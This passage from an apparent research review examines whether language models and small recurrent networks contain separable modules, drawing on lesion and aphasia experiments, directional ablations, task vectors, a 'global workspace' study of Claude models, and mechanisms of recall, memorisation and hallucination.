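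They found both types of lesion for 13 combinations of model and task. In the median pair, 54% of the smaller lesion's heads also belonged to the larger one. (Two lesions of 100 heads each, with 54 in common, would overlap by 37% on the measure used earlier for circuits.) The lesions shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, and the median rank correlation between the two effects was 0.93.

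The remaining heads do not look like modules for grammar or meaning either. Removing a grammar module should break the model's grammar on any topic. But when the researchers gave the damaged models other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the type of aphasia that the lesion was meant to cause. The models were worse at language in general, answering a median of 4 out of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 before the damage. The search had chosen heads for their effect on one answer, so the lesions it found may have been outliers.

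Directions in the models' activity carried over better than head lesions did. To get a direction for Broca's aphasia, the researchers averaged a model's activity while it read transcripts from people with the condition, then subtracted the average for healthy speakers. They added this difference to the residual stream of an undamaged model, and did the same for Wernicke's aphasia. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for the head lesions in the same models. The Broca and Wernicke directions were similar, with a median cosine of 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

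This is weaker evidence for modules than it may seem, because a model that can represent how people with aphasia talk can also imitate them. Adding the direction may only cue the model to imitate aphasic speech, leaving its grammar intact.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion parameters each, without searching for particular disorders. They set some or all of the weights in one part of one layer to zero and had another language model check the answers for symptoms of aphasia. Answers showed at least one symptom about equally often after damage to attention (56.8%) and to MLPs (59.4%). The mix of symptoms differed slightly but reliably: MLP damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic answers, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the sounds of words.

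The damaged models did not resemble patients closely. They got stuck repeating themselves in 43.4% of answers, compared with 10.9% for people, although always choosing the most likely next word may have contributed to this. In a smaller set of texts checked by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human samples but none of the 255 model samples fitted a classical type of aphasia. A Broca-like lesion found by searching is therefore a poor guide to what typical damage does.

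A model's design may affect how separable its functions are. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary transformer, OLMo, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them. The researchers trained copies of both models on transcripts of each type of aphasia, ranked the neurons or experts by how much they contributed to that training, and damaged up to 2% of them.

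Wang and colleagues scored the damaged models on a text version of a clinical test that runs from 0 to 100. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up lowering the score by similar amounts. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered it faster, which they take as a sign of more separable functions. But a single overall score cannot show a double dissociation, because the Wernicke lesion may simply have been more harmful. Their better evidence is that the two sets of experts in OLMoE mattered for more distinct groups of grammatical phenomena than the two sets of neurons in OLMo.

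### Damage that other components hide

Removing a component can also understate how much it normally contributes, because undamaged components compensate. Suppose head A raises a model's preference for the right price by 3 units. Head B, in a later layer, could supply the same price but adds almost nothing when A has already done so. If a researcher removes A, B adds 2 units, so the preference falls by only 1. Removing B alone has almost no effect. The researcher can't tell from either result that A normally contributes 3 units or that B can replace most of that contribution.

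Compensation can create a false dissociation. If B can compensate for the loss of A when the model estimates a price but not when it recalls one, removing A impairs only recall. A then looks like part of a memory module, even though the model normally uses it for both tasks. The researcher can check for this by holding B at its normal activity while removing A, which reveals the full loss of 3 units in both tasks.

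Another check is to remove several components together. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms when they damaged single layers of a model with 7 billion parameters, but the model got stuck repeating itself in 41% of answers when they zeroed a quarter of the weights in one part of the MLPs across several layers. Other layers may have been compensating for the single-layer damage, or a larger model may have more capacity to spare. Compensation might also help explain why ablating the top neurons for physical reasoning impaired it so little in the model that Han and colleagues tested. But removing more components also makes the damage more likely to reach a shared core.

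### Modules made of directions

All these lesions remove whole neurons, heads or weights. A module might instead consist of directions in the network's activity, each spread over many neurons. Suppose two neurons carry a recall signal, r, and an estimation signal, e:

neuron 1 = r − e

neuron 2 = r + e

If r is 4 and e is 2, the neurons have activities of 2 and 6. Setting neuron 1 to zero changes both signals to 3, so it damages both functions. But a researcher who knows the pattern can work out r and e, set e to zero, and convert the signals back into neuron activities. Both neurons then have an activity of 4, and the recall signal does not change.

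In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) search for such patterns with three kinds of transformation. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it can find modules made of whole neurons. A rotation can also find modules made of perpendicular directions, like r and e in the example. An invertible linear map can also stretch and slant the activity, so it can separate directions that are not perpendicular. They limit how unevenly this map can stretch different directions.

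Each transformation turns the network's activity into three blocks of numbers: one for task 1, one for task 2 and a remainder. During training, the transformation learns to put enough information in each task's block to produce the right answers. The researchers then run the network and, at every time step, set one block to zero, convert the result back into neuron activity and let the network continue.

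They measure the outcome with a double dissociation index:

index = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

S₁ and S₂ are the accuracy losses on the tasks the researchers meant to damage, and C₁ and C₂ are the losses on the tasks they meant to spare. If removing the first block lowers accuracy by 60 points on task 1 and 10 points on task 2, and removing the second lowers it by 50 points on task 2 and 15 points on task 1, the index is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. The index approaches 1 for a perfect double dissociation.

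Saha and colleagues applied this to recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. They trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks from a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues. In one task, the network sees a stimulus and must respond in the opposite direction. In another, it sees two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one. These tasks use the same kind of material but need different operations, so comparing them is more relevant to recalling and estimating than comparing grammar with physics.

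Some networks used the softplus function to compute each neuron's output, and others used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. A neuron counted as specialised for one of the two tasks if its activity varied at least three times as much in that task as in the other. By this measure, 74% of neurons were specialised in the softplus networks, compared with only 30% in the tanh networks.

| What the researchers removed | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
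|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better set of whole neurons raised the tanh figure only to 0.08. So the tanh networks had separable directions without separable neurons, as Driscoll and colleagues had suggested. The improvement from 0.37 to 0.47 means less than the improvement from 0.00 to 0.37, because 0.47 is the best result from all the settings the researchers tried, and the linear map started from the rotation they had already found.

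The index was at or near zero for tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Such tasks could still have specialised parts. For example, the delayed task might use the same comparison as the immediate one plus a memory store. Removing the store would then impair only the delayed task, but removing the comparison would impair both, so the index would be zero. Recalling and imagining have this relationship in the simulation by Spens and Burgess, where only recall needs the encoder.

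A second experiment found both shared and specialised parts. Ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion directions | 51% | 84% |
| Colour directions | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

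Only the linear map separated motion from colour in these networks. Removing the remainder lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so the two tasks also depend on something they share.

### Could the map create the separation?

Saha and colleagues used the motion and colour networks to test whether a flexible enough map could produce a double dissociation in any network. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts but in different directions scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. So neither flexibility alone nor training on shuffled answers creates the separation.

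These controls do not rule out a subspace illusion, in which removing a direction impairs a task even though the network wasn't using that direction. Suppose neuron 1 records motion but has no effect on later parts of the network, and neuron 2 is normally silent but strongly affects the answer. Their activities are 4 and 0. Removing the direction in which both neurons rise equally leaves activities of 2 and −2. The change in neuron 2 causes the network to give the wrong answer about the motion. Random maps and shuffled answers would rarely reproduce this error, because the illusion depends on a direction that carries information about motion.

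The small losses on the spared task make an illusion less likely, since stray activity would probably disrupt both tasks. A more direct test would check whether the remaining activity stays within its normal range after the removal, and whether later computations read from the removed direction.

The results for language models are weaker evidence because the experiments did not damage the models. Saha and colleagues trained maps to group paraphrases in one subspace and sentences with the same grammatical pattern in another. They then tested whether each subspace could retrieve the right kind of match for a new sentence, and scored the advantage of the right subspace over the wrong one. A score of 0 meant no advantage, and 1 meant that only the right subspace found matches. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), a map that only reordered the neurons scored 0 for both grammar and meaning, while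 a linear map scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning.

The same method separated the content of pictures from their artistic style in most of the image models the researchers tested, but not in the ResNet family. When they shuffled the content and style labels, the separation disappeared. The method also did not separate a picture's content from its category, which is the correct result because the content already reveals the category.

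The paper's abstract describes the language and vision results as dissociations under ablation, but retrieval only shows where a model holds information. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that predicted the strength of the evidence well, yet removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a point. GPT-2 XL might likewise hold grammar and meaning in separate directions but still write grammatical and sensible sentences without them.

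Even when removing directions impairs one task and spares another, the same weights may perform both. The networks trained on the tasks from Yang and colleagues receive a signal indicating which task to perform, and that signal could move their activity into different directions for different tasks. Removing one set of directions might then erase the signal along with the computation. Saha and colleagues did not test whether restoring the signal would restore performance, as it should if the removal damaged only the signal.

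## Testing whether shared components change their work with the task

Two tasks can share nearly all their components and still differ because of the few they don't share. Suppose recalling a price and estimating one use the same 95 neurons, and each task also uses 5 neurons of its own. The tasks then share 95 of the 105 neurons, or about 90%. But if the shared neurons do the same thing in both tasks, such as representing that the text is about a kettle, then the answers can differ only because of the unshared neurons, which form two small modules, one for each task.

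The procedural explanation therefore needs more than overlap. The shared components must also do different work when the task changes, just as the café store spreads its weight over different records when the cue changes. A researcher could test this with a receipt that lists a kettle at $42 and a toaster at $30:

1. Keep the receipt and the model's weights fixed, and change only the question, from the price of the kettle to the total.
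2. Under each question, change one price and record how much each component's output changes. This shows what the component responds to.
3. Under each question, nudge a component's output and record how later components change. This shows what the component affects.
4. Go back to the first question, change the model's internal activity to what it would be under the second, and repeat the measurements.

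If a head responds only to the $42 under the first question but to both prices under the second, its work has changed with the task. A head that behaves identically under both questions is shared, but it can't explain why the answers differ. The last step keeps the written question the same, so it tests whether the model's internal state controls what the heads do.

### Task vectors

The idea of changing the task from inside the model comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", a model will usually answer "Rome" without being told to name capitals. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) found that models often compress such examples into a single pattern of activity, called a task vector. A model given only this vector and a new query behaves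 much as if it had seen the examples.

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes a way to find a task vector, a pattern of model activity that can stand in for the solved examples in a prompt. The task was to copy the first of two items joined by an @ sign. The researchers collected 100 prompts with 60 solved examples each and derived a vector for each layer from the model's activity. They then inserted each vector at the equals sign of prompts with no examples, tested it on 100 new queries, and chose the layer with the highest accuracy. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if the model performs nearly as well with the vector as with the examples, and better than it does without either. The vector comes from prompts that lack the new query, so it can't simply contain the answer.

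*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that only a small number of attention heads carry this information. Adding one of the paper's function vectors in the late layers had almost no effect. If the vector worked just by making certain words more likely, it should have worked there too, so it seems to need later components to act on it. Todd and colleagues concluded that these vectors are "references to functions".

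The vectors for "give the capital" and "give the language" might activate different components, or they might make the same components work differently. The model's answers would look the same either way, so to tell which is happening, researchers have to examine what happens inside the model after the vector arrives.

### One memory ring for two tasks

This is easier to test in small recurrent networks, because researchers can follow the activity of the whole network. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained such networks on up to 15 tasks, with a rule input indicating which task to perform. The networks reused dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns of activity that carry out a particular computation.

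One motif stores a direction. In a task called MemoryPro, the network receives a stimulus indicating a direction, such as 90°, and has to respond in that direction after the stimulus has disappeared. In MemoryAnti, it has to respond in the opposite direction, 270°. During the delay before the response, the network's activity moves towards fixed points, which are states where it stops changing. These points form a ring, and each position on it represents a direction.

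Both tasks use the same ring. While the stimulus is visible, the rule input affects where on the ring the activity goes, so a 90° stimulus leads to the 90° position in one task and the 270° position in the other. During the response period, the ring rotates so that the output weights can read out the stored direction.

Driscoll and colleagues checked that this was one ring rather than two similar ones by blending the two rule inputs in small steps, from pure MemoryAnti to pure MemoryPro. The ring was present at every step and moved smoothly. For two tasks with less in common, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place partway through. The jump is weaker evidence than the smooth path, because another way of blending the inputs might have avoided it. Networks nearly ten times larger still shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing.

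A learning experiment also supports the procedural explanation. The researchers trained networks on two tasks, one requiring a response in the opposite direction and the other requiring memory of a direction. They then froze everything the networks had learned and trained only a new rule input for MemoryAnti, which needs both abilities. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as networks that had trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks never trained to respond in the opposite direction learned it slowly and unreliably. So a network that already has the right motifs can perform a new task with little more than a new rule input.

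The motifs themselves resemble modules. In networks whose neurons can't have negative activity, groups of neurons specialise in particular motifs. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced the group for delayed responses, performance dropped only on tasks with a delayed response. These networks therefore have separate modules for the steps of a task, and different tasks share those steps. If a language model works in the same way, recalling a price and estimating one might share the step that finds relevant prices and differ in what follows.

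### Two questions about the same three facts

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) carried out versions of all four steps on language models in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. Each prompt states whether there is a link from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C, where A, B and C are points with made-up names. One question asks whether the first two links are both present, making a path from A to C. The other asks whether the direct link is present. If the path exists but the direct link doesn't, the answer is "true" to the first question and "false" to the second.

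They studied five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Falcon-H1. They measured two things at four sites in each model: three attention heads at different depths and one later point in the residual stream.

Influence is how much a later site changes when the researcher nudges an earlier head up and then down by a fixed amount. Importance is how much the model's preference for the correct answer falls when the researcher replaces a site's activity with its average. A head can be equally important for two questions but mainly influence one later head under the first question and a different one under the second.

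In the smallest model, changing the question more than doubled the first head's influence on the third and nearly eliminated its influence on the second. Influence also changed in the other four models, and its pattern changed more than the pattern of importance did. That comparison is limited because the point in the residual stream accounted for at least 97.8% of the importance measure (in squared size), which left the importance pattern little room to change.

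Leaving that point out gives a mixed result. In the table, 0° means the relative pattern was the same for both questions, and larger angles mean it changed more.

| Model | Change in influence among the heads | Change in importance of the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 8.5° | 12.7° |

None of the four differences between influence and importance is statistically reliable. In Gemma, the relative influence of the three heads barely changed.

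Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the internal activity for one fact, for instance from "absent" to "present", without changing the prompt. In Gemma and Qwen, this moved the answer much more when the question depended on that fact than when it didn't. The difference was 13 to 17 logits in Gemma and 36 to 52 in Qwen. Logits are the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities, and adding 13 to an answer's logit multiplies its odds by more than 400,000. Both models therefore use the same fact very differently depending on the question. Restoring later activity near the end of the prompt removed about half of the difference in Gemma and nearly all of it in Qwen.

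### Switching the task from inside

In the main experiment, the prompt contains the three facts, numbered, and either the question "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett made a task vector by subtracting the average activity under the Fact 1 question from the average under the Fact 2 question. They used only cases where both questions had the same answer, so that the vector would represent which fact was asked about and not whether the answer was "true" or "false".

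They added the vector before layer 12 while the prompt still asked about Fact 1, and subtracted it when the prompt asked about Fact 2. On all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, both models switched to the answer for the other fact. On the 512 prompts where the answers agreed, both models stayed correct. Random changes of the same size switched no answers.

The vector also changed what the heads responded to. The next table shows how strongly the output of each of the two later heads in each model changed when one fact changed, before and after the researchers added the vector. The written question was always about Fact 1.

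| Head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, second head | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, third head | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, second head | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, third head | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

Each head responded to Fact 2 almost exactly as strongly as it had to Fact 1. The researchers repeated this measurement on every head in both models, 672 in Gemma and 1,600 in Qwen, so the result does not depend on which heads they chose. On a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is a complete switch, the median head in the last third of the layers after the edit scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

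This is good evidence that the heads are shared, but it may not show that each head works differently. A loudspeaker plays a different song when someone retunes the radio, but it still works the same way. Similarly, a few earlier components might select the fact, and most of the later heads might just pass on the result. This is compatible with the procedural explanation only if those earlier components don't do most of the computation.

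To test whether the connection between the second and third heads also changes, the researchers made small changes to the second head and measured how the third responded. They summarised the results in a response map, a table of numbers used to predict the third head's change from the second's. They made one map before adding the task vector and another after. Then they altered the second head in a new way, giving it the output it would have had if one fact were different, and predicted the effect on the third.

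In Gemma, the map for the current task had 53.6% less error than the average of the two maps. In Qwen, the reduction was only 5.0%. The Qwen result is hard to interpret because neither prediction was good. Even the map for the current task had 81% of the error from predicting no change, compared with 18% in Gemma. The connection in Qwen may hardly depend on the task, or a simple map of this kind may describe it badly.

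Another experiment kept the nudge the same and varied only whether it was relevant. The models were asked whether two links were both present, so one link mattered only if the other was there. When the link mattered, nudging the second head had a squared effect on the third head that was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, as when it didn't. The researchers had first fine-tuned both models on such questions, and after they allowed for random nudges, the increase in Gemma held for only one of the two links.

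The chosen heads also contributed little to the switch. Returning either of the two later heads to its original output undid only 0.6% to 1.6% of the change in the answer. The heads reflect the change in task, but most of the switch must go through other components or through many heads together.

The tasks are also closely related. Reading Fact 1 and reading Fact 2 are the same operation on different items, like recalling the price of a kettle and then the price of a toaster. Asking about the path requires combining two facts, but none of the tasks resembles inventing or estimating. The experiments show that a task vector can redirect shared heads from one stored fact to another, but they don't test whether a task vector could turn recall into estimation.

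### A workspace that many operations use

Operations can share information even if different components carry them out. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this kind of sharing in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They started from global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the brain work largely in isolation and exchange selected information through a common hub.

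For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the residual stream that, on average over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They call activity that combines a small number of these directions the J-space. It can reveal steps that never appear in the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" is active. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

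The researchers then tested whether different operations use the same direction. They made the same replacement of "France" with "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China each time. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words, such replacements produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

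These results show that many operations can use information in the same format, but not that the same components carry out those operations. One set of neurons might find capitals and another might find languages, with both using the direction for France. Global workspace theory itself assumes specialised processors around the hub, but Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of clearly encapsulated modules. Their results therefore don't settle whether different operations share components.

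The best candidates for shared components are the attention heads that copy J-space content from one position in the text to another. The researchers ablated the 1% of heads in the middle layers that do this most selectively. The model could then report a concept planted in its activity only 9% of the time, down from 54%. Its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when random heads were ablated. These heads seem to work across many subjects, but passing on information is only one step in most tasks.

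Other experiments kept the subject matter the same and changed the operation, as a test for horizontal modules should. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

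Line length gave a similar result. When asked how many characters a line contained, the model output 46, and a replacement that mapped numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties changed the output to 65. The same replacement did not affect where the model broke the line when continuing the text, so it must have represented the length in some other form for that task.

So a model can use the same information in two ways, one that depends on the J-space and one that doesn't. Task difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference, because the replacement changed one answer to a specific alternative and left the other task intact. But both ways might still use many of the same heads and neurons, with the information represented in different directions. The J-space also accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and the method only finds concepts with single-token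 names.

The researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position. In the heaviest version of this intervention, the model's accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to near zero. The model could still judge sentiment and find answers in a passage, but it did much worse on trivia questions, which depend on what it learned in training. Recalling a price from a pasted receipt may therefore depend less on the J-space than recalling one learned in training, even though people would call both remembering.

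### Setting or small module

In the experiments with the ring and the numbered facts, the researchers chose the task themselves, through a rule input or an added vector. In ordinary use, a language model needs a selector to choose the task, just as the café store needed one. A task vector might be a setting of one mechanism, or it might belong to a small module that controls the mechanism.

A task vector, like a selector, could count as a module, but only for choosing the task. Mohapatra and Bassett added the same vector for every set of facts, so it could not have supplied the facts. "Setting" is the better word because the vector contains no facts and needs later components to produce an answer.

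*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector may be simpler than it looks, because adding it is rather like giving the model one more example as a cue. The paper also describes the mechanism as poorly understood, so this is still a conjecture.

Blending two settings can help show whether they control one mechanism or select between two. Components of a single mechanism should shift gradually from one kind of work to the other, as the memory ring did, whereas if there are two mechanisms, one set of components should fade out while another takes over. Mohapatra and Bassett added their vector only at full strength, so their results can't show which happens in Gemma or Qwen.

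The heads that produce the task vector are more likely to form a module than the vector itself. To test whether they only choose the task, an experimenter could ablate the heads that Todd and colleagues identified, add the task vector by hand, and see whether performance returns, as in the café store's test for a broken selector. The number of tasks the same heads serve would also matter. A single group that produces the vectors for every task would be one general controller, but if each task had its own group, each group would be a small module, even if the tasks shared all the later machinery.

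Engineers can also build the controller into a network. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* studies networks with a dedicated signal that adjusts their dynamics, modelled on the brain chemicals that change how neurons respond. It tests them on MemoryPro, MemoryAnti and two related tasks. A standard transformer has no such dedicated channel. The heads that determine the task write to the same residual stream as the heads that carry it out, and some heads may do both.

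## Recall, invention and estimation inside language models

Going from recalling a price to making one up is a larger change than switching between two facts in a prompt. Most relevant studies cover only one of these operations.

In this section, recall means that a language model produces a fact or passage that training stored in its weights, such as the price of a well-known kettle. Copying the price from a receipt pasted into the prompt is not recall. Invention means producing plausible content that has no stored source. A user may ask for it, as in a story, or the model may invent an answer to a factual question, which researchers call hallucination. Estimation means producing an approximate quantity, such as the price of kettles in a town the training text never mentioned.

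### How a model recalls a fact

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where GPT models store facts. Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to a name such as "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer predicts that the tower is in Paris. It then restores the original activity in one place at a time to find where this brings the answer back. The MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, mattered most. The researchers also changed a model's answer to Rome by rewriting the weights of one such MLP.

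Causal tracing mostly fails to predict where editing a fact will work best. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that, once they took into account which layer they were editing, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked. An edit can override a fact somewhere other than where the model stores it, so a successful edit is poor evidence of a fact's location.

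Later work treats recall as a series of steps. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found the same steps in Google's Gemma 2 models that earlier studies had found in other models. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name, such as "LeBron" and "James", at the name's last token. Later heads extract the requested attribute, such as a birthplace, and carry it to the position where the model writes its answer. Questions that call for invention or estimation can also name a person or a shop, so those functions might use some of the same heads.

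### Removing the weights behind memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used loss curvature to separate memorised text from other abilities without locating any particular fact. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction.

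Suppose one direction in the weights helps with grammar, and a small change along it adds 1 unit of loss on each of 1,000 texts. Another direction matters only for one memorised passage, and a change of the same size along it adds 50 units on that passage and nothing on the other 999 texts. Averaged over all the texts, the loss rises by 1 unit for the first direction and by only 0.05 for the second. Directions that barely change the average loss are therefore likely to include those that serve a few memorised items.

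Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. They then removed the flattest directions from the MLPs in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. The edit damaged its other abilities much less.

| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept |
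|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recitation did worst partly because it is a strict test. The passages had endings of 48 tokens, and a model that got each token right 93% of the time would get all 48 right only about 3% of the time. Strictness is not the whole explanation, because the edited model also completed only 16.1% of a set of famous quotations whose endings were just eight tokens long, which corresponds to about 80% accuracy per token.

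The edited model lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy hardly changed on questions about a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% on questions about who runs a company. The model also got worse at arithmetic. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised sums or whether exact calculation needs directions that few other tasks use.

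This is weak evidence for a memory module, because the edit divides the weights by how widely the model uses them, and it impaired arithmetic more than factual recall. The results show that remembering from the prompt and remembering from training depend on partly different weights. One of the benchmarks, TriviaQA, can test either kind of remembering, because researchers can include or omit the relevant Wikipedia page. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar difference when they removed J-space directions.

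The edit may also have spared invention. The edited model still wrote varied, coherent text, although it predicted ordinary text somewhat less well. The researchers counted its wrong answers to factual questions as failures of recall, but a plausible wrong answer is also a successful invention. To argue for separate modules, someone would still have to find damage that stops a model from inventing but leaves its recall intact.

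### When a model does not recognise a name

A model that can't recall an answer can say so or make one up. To find out why it does one or the other, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

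One direction was active for known names, such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for unknown ones, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown and the made-up film *20 Angry Men*. Both directions worked for all four kinds of subject.

The researchers then changed the strength of these directions in a chat version of Gemma 2. Normally, this model declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, it declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the weights made it refuse much less often. Strengthening the "known" direction made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. These changes were about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and they had weaker effects in two bigger models.

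The "unknown" direction, which leads to refusal, also interferes with recall. The heads that extract facts normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown" direction lowered their attention even to known names.

In the café example, the check came after the lookup and tested whether the result matched a record. Gemma's check comes before the model has produced an answer and tests whether it recognises the name, so the check can pass even when the model lacks the particular fact.

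*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a failure of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The analysis uses features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer seem to be active by default for any user's question, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them.

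When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the model's "can't answer" features, and the model answers basketball. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress them, so the model apologises instead. This mechanism failed on a request for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had partly activated the "known" features even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

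When nothing stops the model from answering, its ordinary process of answering can produce a false answer, as another of their experiments shows. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model gets from Dallas to Texas, combines Texas with the request for a capital, and answers Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. The features for naming a capital still worked, but the model no longer had the information it needed to choose Austin.

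*Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares the words that a model's internal activity favours when it reads real and invented names. At layer 28, this activity favoured alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie, but only pieces of the name for the invented Ludvig von Vogelkirche. If a model then says what an invented person is famous for, most of the content must come from the question's wording and from what is generally true of famous people. The paper also notes that the spread of the model's output probabilities can't distinguish confident recall from confident hallucination. The sharpness of a lookup failed as a label in the café example for much the same reason.

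On this evidence, a model hallucinates when it runs its usual answering process without the relevant fact and the check that should have stopped it is absent or fails. It doesn't need a separate procedure or component to do this. When Lindsey and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku without a conversation format, it said that Michael Batkin plays pickleball. Training the model to act as an assistant had taught it to decline such questions, so guessing is the older behaviour. The check may well be a small module, but it withholds answers and supplies none of the content of a false one.

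*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how recall gives way to invention when models produce scholarly references. Accuracy rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how often a topic appeared in the training data. At the bottom of the curve, the models made up references that followed a template. We would expect a smooth curve if one process produced both accurate and made-up references, with more or less information to work from. But the curve combines many references, so it could also be smooth if each reference switched abruptly from one mechanism to another.

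The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and many of their interventions worked only when very strong. A few components might also specialise in guessing. To rule that out, a researcher would have to ablate the components that contribute most to false answers and check whether the model still gives true ones.

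### Making things up on request

The evidence about hallucination may not apply to a price invented for a story, because such a price isn't a failed attempt at recall. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored imagination and hallucination in the same answers from 79 models. They counted new content as imagination if the prompt allowed it and as hallucination if it did not. By this standard, a made-up price of $42 could count as imagination or hallucination, depending on whether the user asked for a story or a fact.

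Models that scored higher on imagination tended to hallucinate less. The correlation was negative for all 55 prompts on which the scores varied enough to test, with a median of −0.63. Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination counteracts hallucination and does not derive from it.

That conclusion goes too far. More capable models may be better at both following a prompt and writing something original. The study controlled for general ability, which helps, but a correlation across models can't show which components any one model uses. A model with one generator and a reliable check on its output would also be imaginative and rarely hallucinate.

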